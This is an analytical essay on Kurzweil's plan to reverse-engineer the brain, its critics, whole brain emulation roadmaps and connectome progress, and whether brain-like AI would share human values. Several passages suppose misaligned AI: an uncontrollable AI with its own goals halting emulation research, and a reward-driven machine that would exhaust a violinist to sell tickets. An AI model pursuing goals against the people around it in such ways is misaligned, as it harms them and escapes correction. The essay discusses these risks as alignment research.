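The Texas researchers worked from the bottom up. They simulated a cerebellum with more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 connections. A computer wired it at random within set rules, much as genes are thought to guide the wiring of a real cerebellum. They tested it on a standard learning experiment in which people repeatedly hear a tone together with a puff of air on the eyelid. People learn within one or two hundred trials to blink at the tone alone, and they unlearn this when the puffs stop. After the researchers tuned various parameters, the simulation behaved in roughly the same way. The tuning makes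 that match less impressive, but there was stronger evidence when they removed parts of the network, because the results resembled those from rabbits with damage to the cerebellum.

Kurzweil could cite less progress on the regions further from the senses and muscles. Researchers had preliminary models of two visual areas and had yet to model another thirty-six. He calls the cerebral cortex, which handles planning and most conscious thought, the least understood part of the brain. He places emotional intelligence, including moral sense and the ability to get a joke, at the top of the hierarchy of brain functions.

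He connects this ability with spindle cells, large neurons with long branches that reach many other regions. Humans have about 80,000 of them, gorillas about 16,000 and chimpanzees about 1,800. They are especially active when someone looks at a romantic partner or hears their own child cry. The cells first appear at around four months of age and multiply between the ages of one and three, when children are developing the ability to deal with moral issues. Kurzweil concedes that it will be hard to work out what spindle cells do until researchers have better models of the regions they connect to.

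The project would therefore reach morality and emotion last. If it stopped halfway, engineers might have a machine that hears and moves much as we do but has no moral sense.

### Faster hardware and the 2029 date

Electronic circuits signal at least a million times faster than the connections between neurons, so Kurzweil expects the brain's methods to work much better in a machine. Machines can also share what they learn. One of his companies spent years teaching a computer to recognise continuous speech, and any other computer could then load the result in seconds. He wants engineers to refine and extend the brain's methods and combine them with other AI techniques.

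If the hardware arrives around 2020 and the software takes another decade, human-level AI comes at about the end of the 2020s. Kurzweil had already predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who question it by text can't tell it from a person. He repeated the prediction in 2005 and 2024, and has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

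Kurzweil's forecast once looked extreme but is now fairly ordinary. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined prediction for human-level machines was around 2060. By May 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus agreed with his date, and they have since predicted dates as early as 2026. In July 2026, they predicted "weakly general AI" by August 2028 and the first general AI system by October 2032. But they were reacting to large language models, which developers had built without scanning brains.

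### The genome argument

By Kurzweil's estimate, a mature brain contains about 10^18 bits of information. If engineers had to specify all of it, his plan would be hopeless. He argues that they don't, because the genome contains enough information to start a brain growing and is quite small. The calculation goes like this:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so takes 2 bits to record, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil gives the figure as 800 million.
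2. Most of this is repetition. Compressing it leaves 30 to 100 million bytes in the 2005 book, and about 50 million in the version he defended in 2010.
3. Slightly more than half describes the brain, so the brain's share is about 25 million bytes.
4. At 25 bytes for each line of program code, that is about a million lines.

The figure of a million lines comes from press coverage of a talk Kurzweil gave in August 2010. In the book, he makes a less exact comparison, saying that the compressed genome is smaller than Microsoft Word. The book's wider range would give about 600,000 to 2 million lines. He also says that including the cell's machinery for reading and controlling genes doesn't change the order of magnitude.

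Kurzweil's best illustration is the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons. The genome describes its basic wiring once, and the growing brain repeats the pattern billions of times. Experience then adds about a billion times as much information as the genome held. Kurzweil thinks engineers can leave this added information to learning.

### What Myers and Novella objected to

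The biologist PZ Myers attacked the 2010 talk after reading a press summary. Kurzweil replied that he had never suggested reading the brain's design from the genome. He said he had used the genome to argue that the design's complexity was limited, in answer to people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He added that he expected researchers to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one.

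In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) accepts the clarification but still rejects the argument. He says that genes start a process that gains information at every step as its parts interact. Counting the transistors in an Intel processor won't tell you how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on it. A perfect imitation of the processor wouldn't include the game *Halo: Reach*, and the human equivalent of that software can't be bought separately.

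The neurologist Steven Novella (2010) makes a similar objection in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*. Kurzweil had said that the genome limits the information in the brain before it interacts with its environment. Novella answers that the brain never exists without this interaction, and that its organisation is partly the result of use. The visual cortex organises itself in response to signals from the eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language.

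Kurzweil also pointed to repetition in the cortex, which he said contains about a billion copies of a basic module for recognising patterns. Myers grants that the cortex has broad arrays of similar elements, but says each neuron has a unique shape and connections, and that these differences matter. Novella thinks the argument might work for the primary visual cortex, where neurons form a grid corresponding to the field of view. But nobody knew how a pattern of connections could represent a word, its spelling, its meaning and a person's memories of its use.

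The two sides are measuring different things. Kurzweil's figure is a reasonable limit on what the genes contribute, and it is evidence against the view that all of a mind's complexity has to be present at the start. It doesn't limit the complexity of an adult brain, which he estimates is a billion times greater. It also doesn't measure how hard the design is to find, since even a short program can take a very long time to discover. The genetic program also runs on a growing embryo, so engineers would have to simulate the embryo or invent something that does the same job.

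Myers and Novella show that a brain's design can't be neatly separated from its upbringing. But they don't show that engineers would have to supply the missing information by hand, because a machine can learn too. Since then, fairly short programs have set up and trained large neural networks, with training filling in billions of numbers. This gives some support both to Kurzweil's view that intelligence doesn't take trillions of lines of code and to his critics' view that most of what ends up in a mind comes from outside the original design.

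Myers is more persuasive about the timetable. Kurzweil had given no measure of how much researchers knew about the brain, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning, and without these no one can derive a date from an exponential trend. Myers remarks that a penny in the bank also grows exponentially but won't be a million dollars in twenty years.

Novella is more generous, granting that the genome project sped up and finished early. But he expects the brain to get harder to understand as research progresses, whereas the last tenth of the genome was no harder to decode than the first. His example of a problem that gets harder was speech recognition, Kurzweil's own speciality, where accuracy seemed to have stalled. Neural networks soon made speech recognition good enough for everyday use, which weakens that example. His doubts about the brain have held up better, since nobody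 in late 2026 has a working model of a whole human brain. He also noted that "basic principles" is vague enough for Kurzweil to claim success whenever he likes.

### Pattern recognisers

In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil proposes that the repeated module in the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, is a pattern recogniser made up of about a hundred neurons. In his theory, the neocortex has some 300 million of these recognisers, arranged in a hierarchy. Low-level recognisers respond to simple shapes, such as the crossbar of a capital A. These send signals to recognisers for whole letters, which feed recognisers for words, and much further up are recognisers for things like irony.

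Signals also travel downwards. When the recogniser for "apple" has received the first four letters, it signals the recogniser for E, which will then respond even to a smudged E. Kurzweil holds that the whole neocortex works by this one method, and that what a recogniser represents depends on what it has learned and where it sits in the hierarchy.

If Kurzweil is right, the plan becomes much easier. In 2005 he had described several hundred specialised regions, each with its own pattern of connections. Under the newer theory, engineers could reproduce most of human thought by copying one module many times and giving the copies a lot of training. But the theory closely resembles the layered statistical models that Kurzweil had used for years in speech recognition. His engineering may have found the brain's method, or he may have read his own methods into the brain. The success of such software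 doesn't show which is true, because software can recognise speech without doing it the way a brain does.

### What changed once neural networks worked

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. In the basic version that Kurzweil describes, each unit multiplies its inputs by the strengths of its connections, adds them up and fires if the total passes a threshold. The strengths usually start random. To teach the network to spot corgis, engineers show it labelled photographs and adjust the strengths after each answer, until it can identify the pictures that contain one.

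In the 2024 book, Kurzweil keeps the 2029 date and still believes that AI is following the brain. He says that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, is re-creating the powers of the neocortex. But his 2005 plan was for engineers to understand the brain first and then write the software. He now praises neural networks because they let people "solve problems without understanding them", and he notes that the basic method is older than any detailed knowledge of how real networks of neurons are organised.

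By Kurzweil's account, early neural networks lacked computing power. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early network that recognised printed letters, told him in 1964 that adding layers would overcome its weaknesses, but Rosenblatt had not yet tried it. Between 1969 and 2016, the amount of computing a dollar could buy rose about 2.8 billion times, and networks with a hundred layers became practical. The first stage of Kurzweil's plan, more computing power, thus mattered enormously, while the brain scans and models of brain regions contributed little to this progress.

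He writes that neural networks are "at least roughly" modelled on mammalian brains. The qualification is important because engineers train today's large networks with backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's errors to correct its connections. Kurzweil himself explained in 2005 that backpropagation is not a feasible account of how real brains learn, since mammals don't appear to have the backward connections it would need.

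### From "built on the brain's principles" to "human-like"

According to Kurzweil, functional simulation is enough to re-create "human powers of pattern recognition, intellect, and emotional intelligence". If so, a machine that works on the brain's principles would be human-like without being a copy of anyone, though this depends on which principles the engineers use.

Many of the brain structures Kurzweil wants to copy are not specifically human. One of the researchers he cites chose to model a circuit for balance and coordination because it is nearly the same in all vertebrates. Every mammal has a neocortex. A machine built only on these shared features would be as much like a mouse as like a person. Kurzweil thinks human brains differ from those of other mammals in slight but critical ways, above all in their larger cortex and their spindle cells. He expects these parts to be among the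 hardest to reverse-engineer.

By Kurzweil's figures, an adult brain gets nearly all its information from learning rather than from its genes, so two machines with the same design could turn out very differently if one learned among people and the other in a warehouse.

The inference is most plausible if engineers have modelled every brain region, including those that handle emotion, and given the machine something like a human childhood. It weakens with each region they leave out and each method they improve, and Kurzweil wants them to make improvements. Even a close imitation of the neocortex might not support the inference, because Kurzweil traces basic drives such as fear and pleasure to older parts of the brain in *How to Create a Mind*. A machine could therefore recognise faces and sentences as we do and still want things no human has ever wanted.

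## Which arrives first: brain copies, enhanced people or other AI

Kurzweil's brain-based machines, uploads or enhanced people can answer the worry about alien AI only if they arrive before another method produces a powerful machine. Once an AI with its own goals is too strong for anyone to stop, it will decide whether the brain-scanning laboratories carry on.

The order of arrival begins to matter when AI can do most of what people do, well enough to have a large influence on what happens next. Earlier systems such as Deep Blue don't count, because they didn't hinder neuroscientists' work. An emulation that arrived after more capable AI might still be useful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a recent memo, examines whether emulations could reduce the danger while people are developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It sets aside later uses,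 such as supplying a "ground truth" for human values, which would help only if people got through the dangerous period.

### Early guesses about the order

In his 1993 essay, which predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Vinge argued that enhancing people would be easier than building an AI. The hardest problems are already solved in a working human mind, whereas an AI's builders must first find out what a mind consists of. He considered modest steps as well as brain implants. For example, he wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a person and a computer, to find out how much better the pair could play than the program alone.

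The first steps in enhancing people with computers are easy, but Vinge's argument doesn't show how far enhancement can go. A person with a good search engine can do more than a person without one, but only the search engine improves from year to year.

Yudkowsky took the other side in his 2008 chapter. He argued that the brain didn't evolve to be modified and that anyone improving it has to work on a living person, while AI designers can start again whenever they like and choose a design that is easy to change. Inventors built aircraft without first making an artificial bird, and he saw no reason AI should have to wait for an artificial or improved human brain. But he wrote that he had no strong confidence that AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and that he might change jobs if somebody found a powerful enough way to enhance people.

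People trying to build AI tended to agree with him about the brain. Peter Voss, who founded a company in the early 2000s to develop general-purpose AI, treated intelligence as an engineering problem. He wanted to work out which abilities a general intelligence needs and design a system that has them, without waiting for neuroscientists to explain how the brain does it. Even Moravec, whose robots were to retrace animal evolution, thought imitating nervous systems was a slow way to make progress.

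One weakness of the comparison with aeroplanes is that the Wright brothers knew what flying was and could see at once whether they were doing it, whereas AI researchers had no agreed account of thinking. Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads turns this into an argument for emulation. A programmer can move old software to a new computer without understanding the software, by writing an emulator, a program that behaves like the old machine. If engineers could do this with a brain, they would have a working mind before AI researchers understood how one works.

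In the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that AI was the route most likely to reach full superintelligence first. Brain emulation needed no theoretical breakthrough, but it needed scanners and other tools that didn't exist, so he ruled it out for the next fifteen years or so. He thought a breakthrough in AI was unlikely to come soon, but he couldn't rule it out, because the missing piece might be an idea that would run on an ordinary computer. He expected genetic selection to work too, but slowly, since the children would need about twenty years to grow up. He did not expect brain implants to produce superintelligence.

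Enhancement has barely begun. As of late 2026, nobody has used drugs, genetic changes or implants to make a person think far better than the cleverest people of 1993 did, although implants now let some paralysed people control a computer.

### What it takes to copy a brain

The case for emulation has been worked out in much more detail. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a roadmap after a workshop in Oxford the year before. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a well-defined goal that engineers might reach by extending existing technology, whereas nobody could measure how far away AI was. That made the path to emulation easier to map, but it didn't show which would arrive first.

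They divide the job into scanning, interpretation and simulation. To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it chemically after death, cut it into very thin slices and photograph every slice with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop chose slices 50 nanometres thick, with image points 5 nanometres apart. At that resolution, a scan of a human brain would contain 1.1 × 10^21 voxels (three-dimensional pixels).

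Sandberg and Bostrom estimate how long it would take to slice and scan one brain. A thousand cutting machines, each ten times as fast as the best of 2008, would need three and a half years to slice it. If only a tenth of the voxels needed full resolution, a thousand microscopes, each with a thousand beams scanning a million voxels a second per beam, would record 10^12 voxels a second and finish in just under four years. No such microscopes existed in 2008, but Sandberg and Bostrom expected thousand-beam machines within ten years because chip-makers wanted similar equipment.

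Interpretation turns the pictures into a model. Software has to line up the slices, correct distortions, follow each neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses (the contact points between neurons) and estimate how each one behaves. The last step is the doubtful one, because an electron microscope shows shapes in great detail but very little chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom left open whether anyone could deduce what a synapse does from what it looks like.

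To simulate a brain, engineers need to know how much detail they can leave out. Someone emulating an old computer can copy its bits and ignore the electric currents underneath, because the currents don't affect the result as long as the bits are right. A turbulent fluid can't be simplified this way, because small eddies keep disturbing large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain is like the computer in this respect, and they accept that emulation may be impossible if it isn't.

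*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* describes eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. In an informal workshop poll, most participants thought an emulation would need detail at level 4, 5 or 6. Two hoped a coarser model would do, and two suspected early emulations would need level 8 or 9. The dates below are for a computer that costs $1 million and runs one brain at normal speed.

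| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations a second | Date if supercomputer trends hold | Date if ordinary computer trends hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of its synapses | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also currents, voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
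| 6 | Also concentrations of signalling chemicals and other small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 8 | Also proteins and the states they are in | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

The level 5 figure comes from dividing the brain's neurons into 10^15 small compartments. Each compartment takes about 1,000 operations to update and is updated 10,000 times a second, which gives 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 operations a second. A budget of $1 billion brings the dates forward by 11 years on the supercomputer trend and 19 years on the other.

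The supercomputer dates are too early by the paper's own figures. The table gives 2008 for level 3 because Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos, passed 10^15 operations a second that year. But an appendix puts Roadrunner's price at about $100 million, a hundred times the $1 million the table assumes. At the paper's expected rate of a tenfold improvement every 3.7 years, correcting for this adds a little over seven years to each date and moves level 5 to about 2040. That still fits the paper's conclusion that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is detailed enough. According to the paper, the most likely constraints are computing power and money for scanning plants.

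Sandberg and Bostrom also saw that AI might arrive before brain emulation, and that each project could help the other. Powerful AI could speed up neuroscience, and a team that had worked out the cortex's circuits and learning rules might use them to build a general learning machine long before it could copy anyone's brain. The second possibility worried participants in a workshop linked to the 2011 Singularity Summit.

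### When Sandberg expected an emulation

The roadmap's dates are for hardware alone. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when everything would be ready. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with random inputs and looks at the spread of the answers. Sandberg's computer ran 100,000 scenarios, each in five steps:

1. Pick a level of detail, most often near level 5, and look up how much computing it takes.
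2. Pick a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Pick a future for the price of computing, using curves that fit past prices but eventually level off. The hardware is ready in the year when the budget buys enough of it.
4. Pick a year within the next thirty when scanning research begins on an industrial scale. Add a number of years for the scanner, typically about ten, and a much less certain number for the neuroscience that turns scans into working models.
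5. Take the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanner and neuroscience. That is when emulation arrives.

In one possible scenario, industrial scanning begins in 2025 and succeeds in 2037, enough computing power is available by 2055, and the necessary neuroscience is complete in 2065. Emulation would then arrive in 2065, ten years after computers became powerful enough to run it.

Half of the successful scenarios produce an emulation before 2064, a quarter before 2053 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4 percent do so before 2040. All these figures assume that emulation is possible, and the dates exclude the fifth of scenarios in which the hardware never becomes good enough. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, the median date moved only to 2059, but the share of scenarios without adequate hardware rose to half.

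Hardware comes last in 56 percent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. If hardware comes last, people will see emulated mice and monkeys first and have years of warning. If neuroscience comes last, computers may already be cheap when it is solved, and a million dollars might immediately run many emulations, or billions in extreme scenarios.

Sandberg says that the results largely reflect his own guesses and that readers should treat them very cautiously. His weakest guess is how long the neuroscience will take, because nobody can tell what kind of problem it is until much of it has been solved. The calculation leaves out AI, both as something that speeds up the research and as a competitor. Still, Sandberg was sympathetic to emulation and had studied it for years, and in his model it has only about a one in forty chance of arriving by 2040. In July 2026,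 Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in 2032.

### How much of a brain researchers have mapped

The roadmap proposed starting with worms and working up to insects, mice and people. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field's progress, and the final version of the male fly map has since appeared.

| Animal | Neurons | Most complete wiring map |
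|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Whole nervous system, in about ten animals |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; checking under way in 2025 |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | Brain and nerve cord of one male; brain of one female |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2 percent of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain |

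The fly is the great success of brain mapping so far. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* maps every neuron in a single male's brain and nerve cord, with the millions of connections between them. The journal version came out on 3 September 2026, two years after the map of a female brain, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system includes all 166,000 neurons*. The work took about four years and found more than 300 million connections, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. Comparing the maps, the researchers found 289 neurons that only the male has and 71 that only the female has. Because there is only one complete map for each sex, nobody yet knows how much two ordinary flies differ, so it is hard to tell which features flies share and which would make an emulation a copy of this particular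 fly.

The human sample came from the temporal cortex of a woman who had surgery for epilepsy. It is less than a millionth of a brain, and its data filled 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Software picked out about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, but it made mistakes, and experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron. The first release had 104 corrected cells. At that pace, checking all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 150 million people a year.

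The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. The project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a human map would still cost nearly $100 billion.

Estimates for the mouse show how much costs depend on automatic checking. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, which estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human checking another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues say the newest software cuts the cost of checking to about that of imaging, at least for cubic-millimetre samples.

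Other researchers hope to avoid most of the microscopy. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes a method that gives each neuron its own genetic label and reads which labels meet at each synapse. So far the method has mapped just over 1,000 neurons in one circuit of the mouse brain.

A wiring map is only the first part of an emulation. Biologists published the worm's wiring map in 1986, and forty years later no one has faithfully emulated a worm. Computer models reproduce some of its behaviour, which Zanichelli and colleagues regard as real progress. But the map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or which chemicals change its effect, and researchers have to work these out by watching living neurons. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and 80 percent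 of a larval zebrafish's brain. They last minutes or hours and are usually too slow to detect single nerve impulses.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom rightly saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately. They also noted that the worm's neurons were too small for easy electrical measurements, which turned out to be a more central problem than the price of computers. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Neuroscience therefore looks more likely to come last than Sandberg assumed in his model.

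### Simulations the size of a brain

Computer simulations of a whole human brain have the right number of neurons but not the right connections, because nobody knows what the connections are. Headlines about these simulations can therefore make copying a brain seem closer than it is.

Yamazaki and colleagues used Japan's K computer to simulate a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. They connected the neurons at random, following statistical patterns that anatomists had found. The model's firing rates looked realistic during an eye-movement reflex, but each second of activity took almost ten minutes to compute. Lu and colleagues later simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a whole human brain, with 47.8 trillion synapses. A real brain has at least twice as many synapses, and perhaps twenty times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such work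 as a test of what computers can handle.

The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, tried to be much more faithful to biology on a smaller scale. Its largest recent model represents 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team filled a virtual block of tissue with computer-generated neurons, connected them wherever their branches came close together, and removed connections until the density matched measurements. The model behaves like living cortex in several tests, but many different combinations of settings can produce the same activity, so a good match doesn't prove that the model works the way the cortex does. The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related aims in 2013 with about a billion euros. An essay on the State of Brain Emulation Report's website (2025) says this line of work produced useful tools and data, but that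 several of its original goals were harder to reach than expected.

Fly models are far smaller but more informative, because they use a real wiring map. Researchers have used the wiring of an adult fly to build models of its entire brain that correctly predict how some neurons respond during feeding and grooming. This is the best evidence so far that a wiring map contains much of what an emulation needs, though predicting the activity of a few circuits is far short of reproducing the behavior of a particular fly.

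The fastest supercomputers now have enough raw speed for the coarser levels of brain simulation. In 2022 they passed 10^18 operations a second, the roadmap's figure for level 4. Level 5 would take thousands of times more. Simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain are now limited by memory and the links between processors.

The people closest to the work think brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, could be emulated within a decade for a few hundred million dollars. They are partly appealing for that money, so their estimates are probably somewhat optimistic, but even they don't promise a human emulation soon. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says it is "likely a few decades away". Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people worldwide who work directly on brain emulation.

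### What today's AI owes to neuroscience

While those few hundred people were working towards a fly brain, other researchers built today's language models. If these models drew heavily on the study of the brain, Kurzweil could say that brain reverse-engineering had arrived first after all, in a looser form than he planned.

AI has certainly borrowed from brain research, mostly decades ago. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that became the basis for artificial neural networks. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges in one small part of the view. Their work inspired a layered network that the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980, and later networks with a similar structure transformed image recognition. Reinforcement learning started from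 the work of psychologists who trained animals with rewards, so it draws more on the study of behaviour than on the study of brains.

The later steps drew much less on brain research. Researchers at Google designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, for machine translation in 2017. Its "attention" component determines how much each word should affect the reading of the others, and nobody derived it from a brain circuit. Sometimes ideas passed from computer science to neuroscience. In the 1990s neuroscientists recognised the activity of certain dopamine cells as an error signal that computer scientists had already invented for learning machines.

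None of these ideas came from a connectome. Today's language models would probably be the same without any of the wiring maps made since 1986. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* calls modern AI "fundamentally different from brains" and compares the two to glass and diamond, which sparkle alike but have different structures. The report seeks funding for brain emulation, which is a reason to stress the difference. But neuroscientists outside that project also describe the fly's lessons for AI as still to come. Carlos Ribeiro, who led one of the studies published with the male fly map, told Live Science that the fly's nervous system "could suggest principles" for more efficient artificial systems.

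The comparison between AI and flight has held up fairly well. Early aircraft designers learned from birds, and the Wright brothers watched how birds twist their wings to turn, but nobody had to understand a bird's muscles and nerves to build a working aircraft. Similarly, AI researchers borrowed the artificial neuron and some ideas about layers and rewards, then made most of their progress with more computing power, more data and better training methods.

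AI now does much of the work of mapping brains. It traces neurons through electron microscope images, and the latest programs have cut some important kinds of error at least tenfold. More capable AI could bring emulation forward by decades, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2008. But an emulation that depends on help from very powerful AI can't arrive before that AI does. For a human emulation to come first without such help, developers would have to avoid building the kind of AI Yudkowsky feared until 2064, the middle date in Sandberg's model.

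## Whether a machine modelled on the brain would share human values

Suppose the first machine to think as well as a person were a neuromorphic AI, one that works on the brain's principles. Kurzweil expected such a machine to have human emotional intelligence as well. Whether it would share human values depends on which parts of the brain its engineers copied, because the parts that learn may not be the parts that determine what a person wants.

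### Learning machinery and inborn drives

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has worked out this division in the most detail. He published *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* as a series of posts in 2022 and was still revising it in 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do.)

Byrnes divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem" and a "Steering Subsystem". The learning part includes the cortex and cerebellum. He thinks it contains no useful knowledge at the start of life and builds up everything a person knows from experience. The steering part is centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep brain structures whose circuits come largely from the genes. It supplies the inborn drives that make pain bad and, when we are hungry, food good.

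The learning machinery and the drives together carry out a form of reinforcement learning. The learning machinery builds a model of the world and predicts where a plan will lead, and the drives determine which results count as rewards. A child doesn't have to learn to like sugar but does have to learn what a bakery is, and after a few visits wants to go there. Byrnes holds that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come from the drives in this way, directly or indirectly.

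Engineers who copy only the learning machinery therefore still have to decide what to reward. Byrnes describes a "reward function slot" in the machine's source code, where programmers can put anything they like. Suppose a concert promoter rewards such a machine for ticket sales. It studies thousands of performances, including those of Clara, the violinist, and learns which phrases make an audience cry. It may predict grieving people better than their friends can. But it uses this knowledge to sell tickets, and it would work Clara to exhaustion if that sold more of them.

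Byrnes defends his view of the drives in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, a summary of his 2026 revisions. He argues that MuZero, a program that learns to play games by reinforcement, would make random moves forever and never develop a concern for justice if its programmers always set the reward to zero. He also cites research on rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociable behaviour. His third argument draws on the philosopher David Hume's claim that facts about how things are cannot tell us how they ought to be, so a cortex that only learns to predict the world would collect facts and never arrive at a goal.

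The MuZero example shows that a learner of this kind needs some reward, but it doesn't show where the human brain's reward comes from. The rodent findings are better evidence of that, although Byrnes is extrapolating when he expects the same to be true of people. He acknowledges that Hume's claim remains controversial.

Researchers also disagree about how much the cortex has to learn. Byrnes thinks Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, would accept most of his view. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would reject it, because they believe evolution equipped the mind with many specialised modules. If they are right, a faithful copy of the cortex would contain more that is specifically human than Byrnes allows. Kurzweil can't easily use this defence, because in his own later theory the neocortex is a single pattern recogniser repeated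 300 million times. A cortex that simple would be easier to copy, but there would be less reason to expect the copy to have human values.

### Why a kind upbringing is not enough

If the machine learns so much from experience, its makers might hope to give it good values by bringing it up well. Yudkowsky had often heard this suggestion, and he attacked it in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from a television story he heard about at a science-fiction convention. A starship captain captures an alien vessel that can pass through asteroids. He pries a lever off its bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too.

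Yudkowsky thinks a loving upbringing works on children because of machinery in their brains. People overlook this machinery because every child has it. Upbringing differs between families, so it seems to be the whole cause of how children turn out.

Yudkowsky argues that children need a great deal of inborn machinery to absorb a culture. "Try raising a fish as a Mormon," he suggests. He compares this to an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather. It needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense cold and grow the coat in response. Someone who sees only the weather and the fur might conclude that the cold alone produced the thick coat.

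The machinery also affects what children take from their surroundings. Children who grow up hearing a pidgin turn it into a creole, with a full grammar that nobody around them spoke. Soviet schools and posters failed to produce selfless workers because no known upbringing makes humans selfless. A machine without this machinery might respond to kindness differently, or not at all. Yudkowsky writes that a machine that wants only paperclips will still want only paperclips after being raised by loving parents.

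In that example, the machine has a fixed goal before its parents meet it. A machine whose goals form as it learns would be easier to influence. But its designers would still have to make sure that kindness influenced it in the right direction, which Yudkowsky regards as the main difficulty.

Byrnes quotes the essay with approval in *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post of his series. He adds that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in human families from birth, with every kindness, and that this often ends in terrible injuries. Although Yudkowsky relies on Tooby, Cosmides and Pinker, whose picture of the mind Byrnes thinks is mistaken, both agree that experience can't give human values to a mind that has nothing human in it to begin with.

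### Copying the drives as well

Kurzweil could reply that the machinery is in the brain too, so engineers can copy it along with everything else. In the starship story, the captain could have studied the alien engine instead of taking the lever, and Yudkowsky accepts that analysing the machinery might work. But he doubts that anyone should copy a child's emotions this way. He calls the human version "sloppy, noisy" and says evolution tested it only under particular conditions. Children test limits and return hatred for hatred, and it would be foolish to build those reactions into a powerful machine. He thinks it would be easier to program a machine that is always kind than one that becomes kind if its parents treat it well.

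This last point is less convincing than the rest. Other things being equal, an unconditional response is simpler than a conditional one, but nobody knows how to write down unconditional kindness. Humans do at least sometimes care about one another, so their brains provide a working example. Yudkowsky imagines programmers writing each reaction line by line, but someone who reverse-engineers a circuit doesn't have to invent it.

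Byrnes describes two broad ways to make a brain-like machine safe. Builders of a "controlled AGI" choose a goal and try to give the machine exactly that goal. Builders of a "social-instinct AGI" reverse-engineer the drives behind human moral feeling, improve them if they can, and install them in the machine. They don't know precisely what goals the machine will end up with, but they trust the process because it resembles the one that produces decent people. Byrnes is somewhat more optimistic that the social-instinct approach is feasible, because there is no example of a controlled AGI in nature, but he wants researchers to pursue both.

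He thinks engineers could edit at least some of the drives. As he currently understands it, the circuit behind pleasure in other people's misfortunes is separate from the one behind compassion for friends, so engineers might be able to turn the first down to zero and the second up beyond anything found in people. He expects side effects and warns that other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

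The edited machine's behaviour would also be harder to predict. If a machine were like a human being in every respect, we could predict its behaviour from what we know about people, but Byrnes is sure that no machine will be that similar. The machine probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community. Its makers will probably understand only part of the circuitry, and he suggests they can realistically hope to find the 20 percent responsible for 80 percent of our social behaviour. They might also give it ten times as many neurons as a human brain can hold.

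Trusting such a machine would require a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings, and nobody has one. Byrnes sees no clear link between intelligence and goodness among people. He contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who as far as he knows was both brilliant and good, with William Shockley, a brilliant physicist whom he detests. Even if there were a link, he would hesitate to assume it held for minds far beyond ours.

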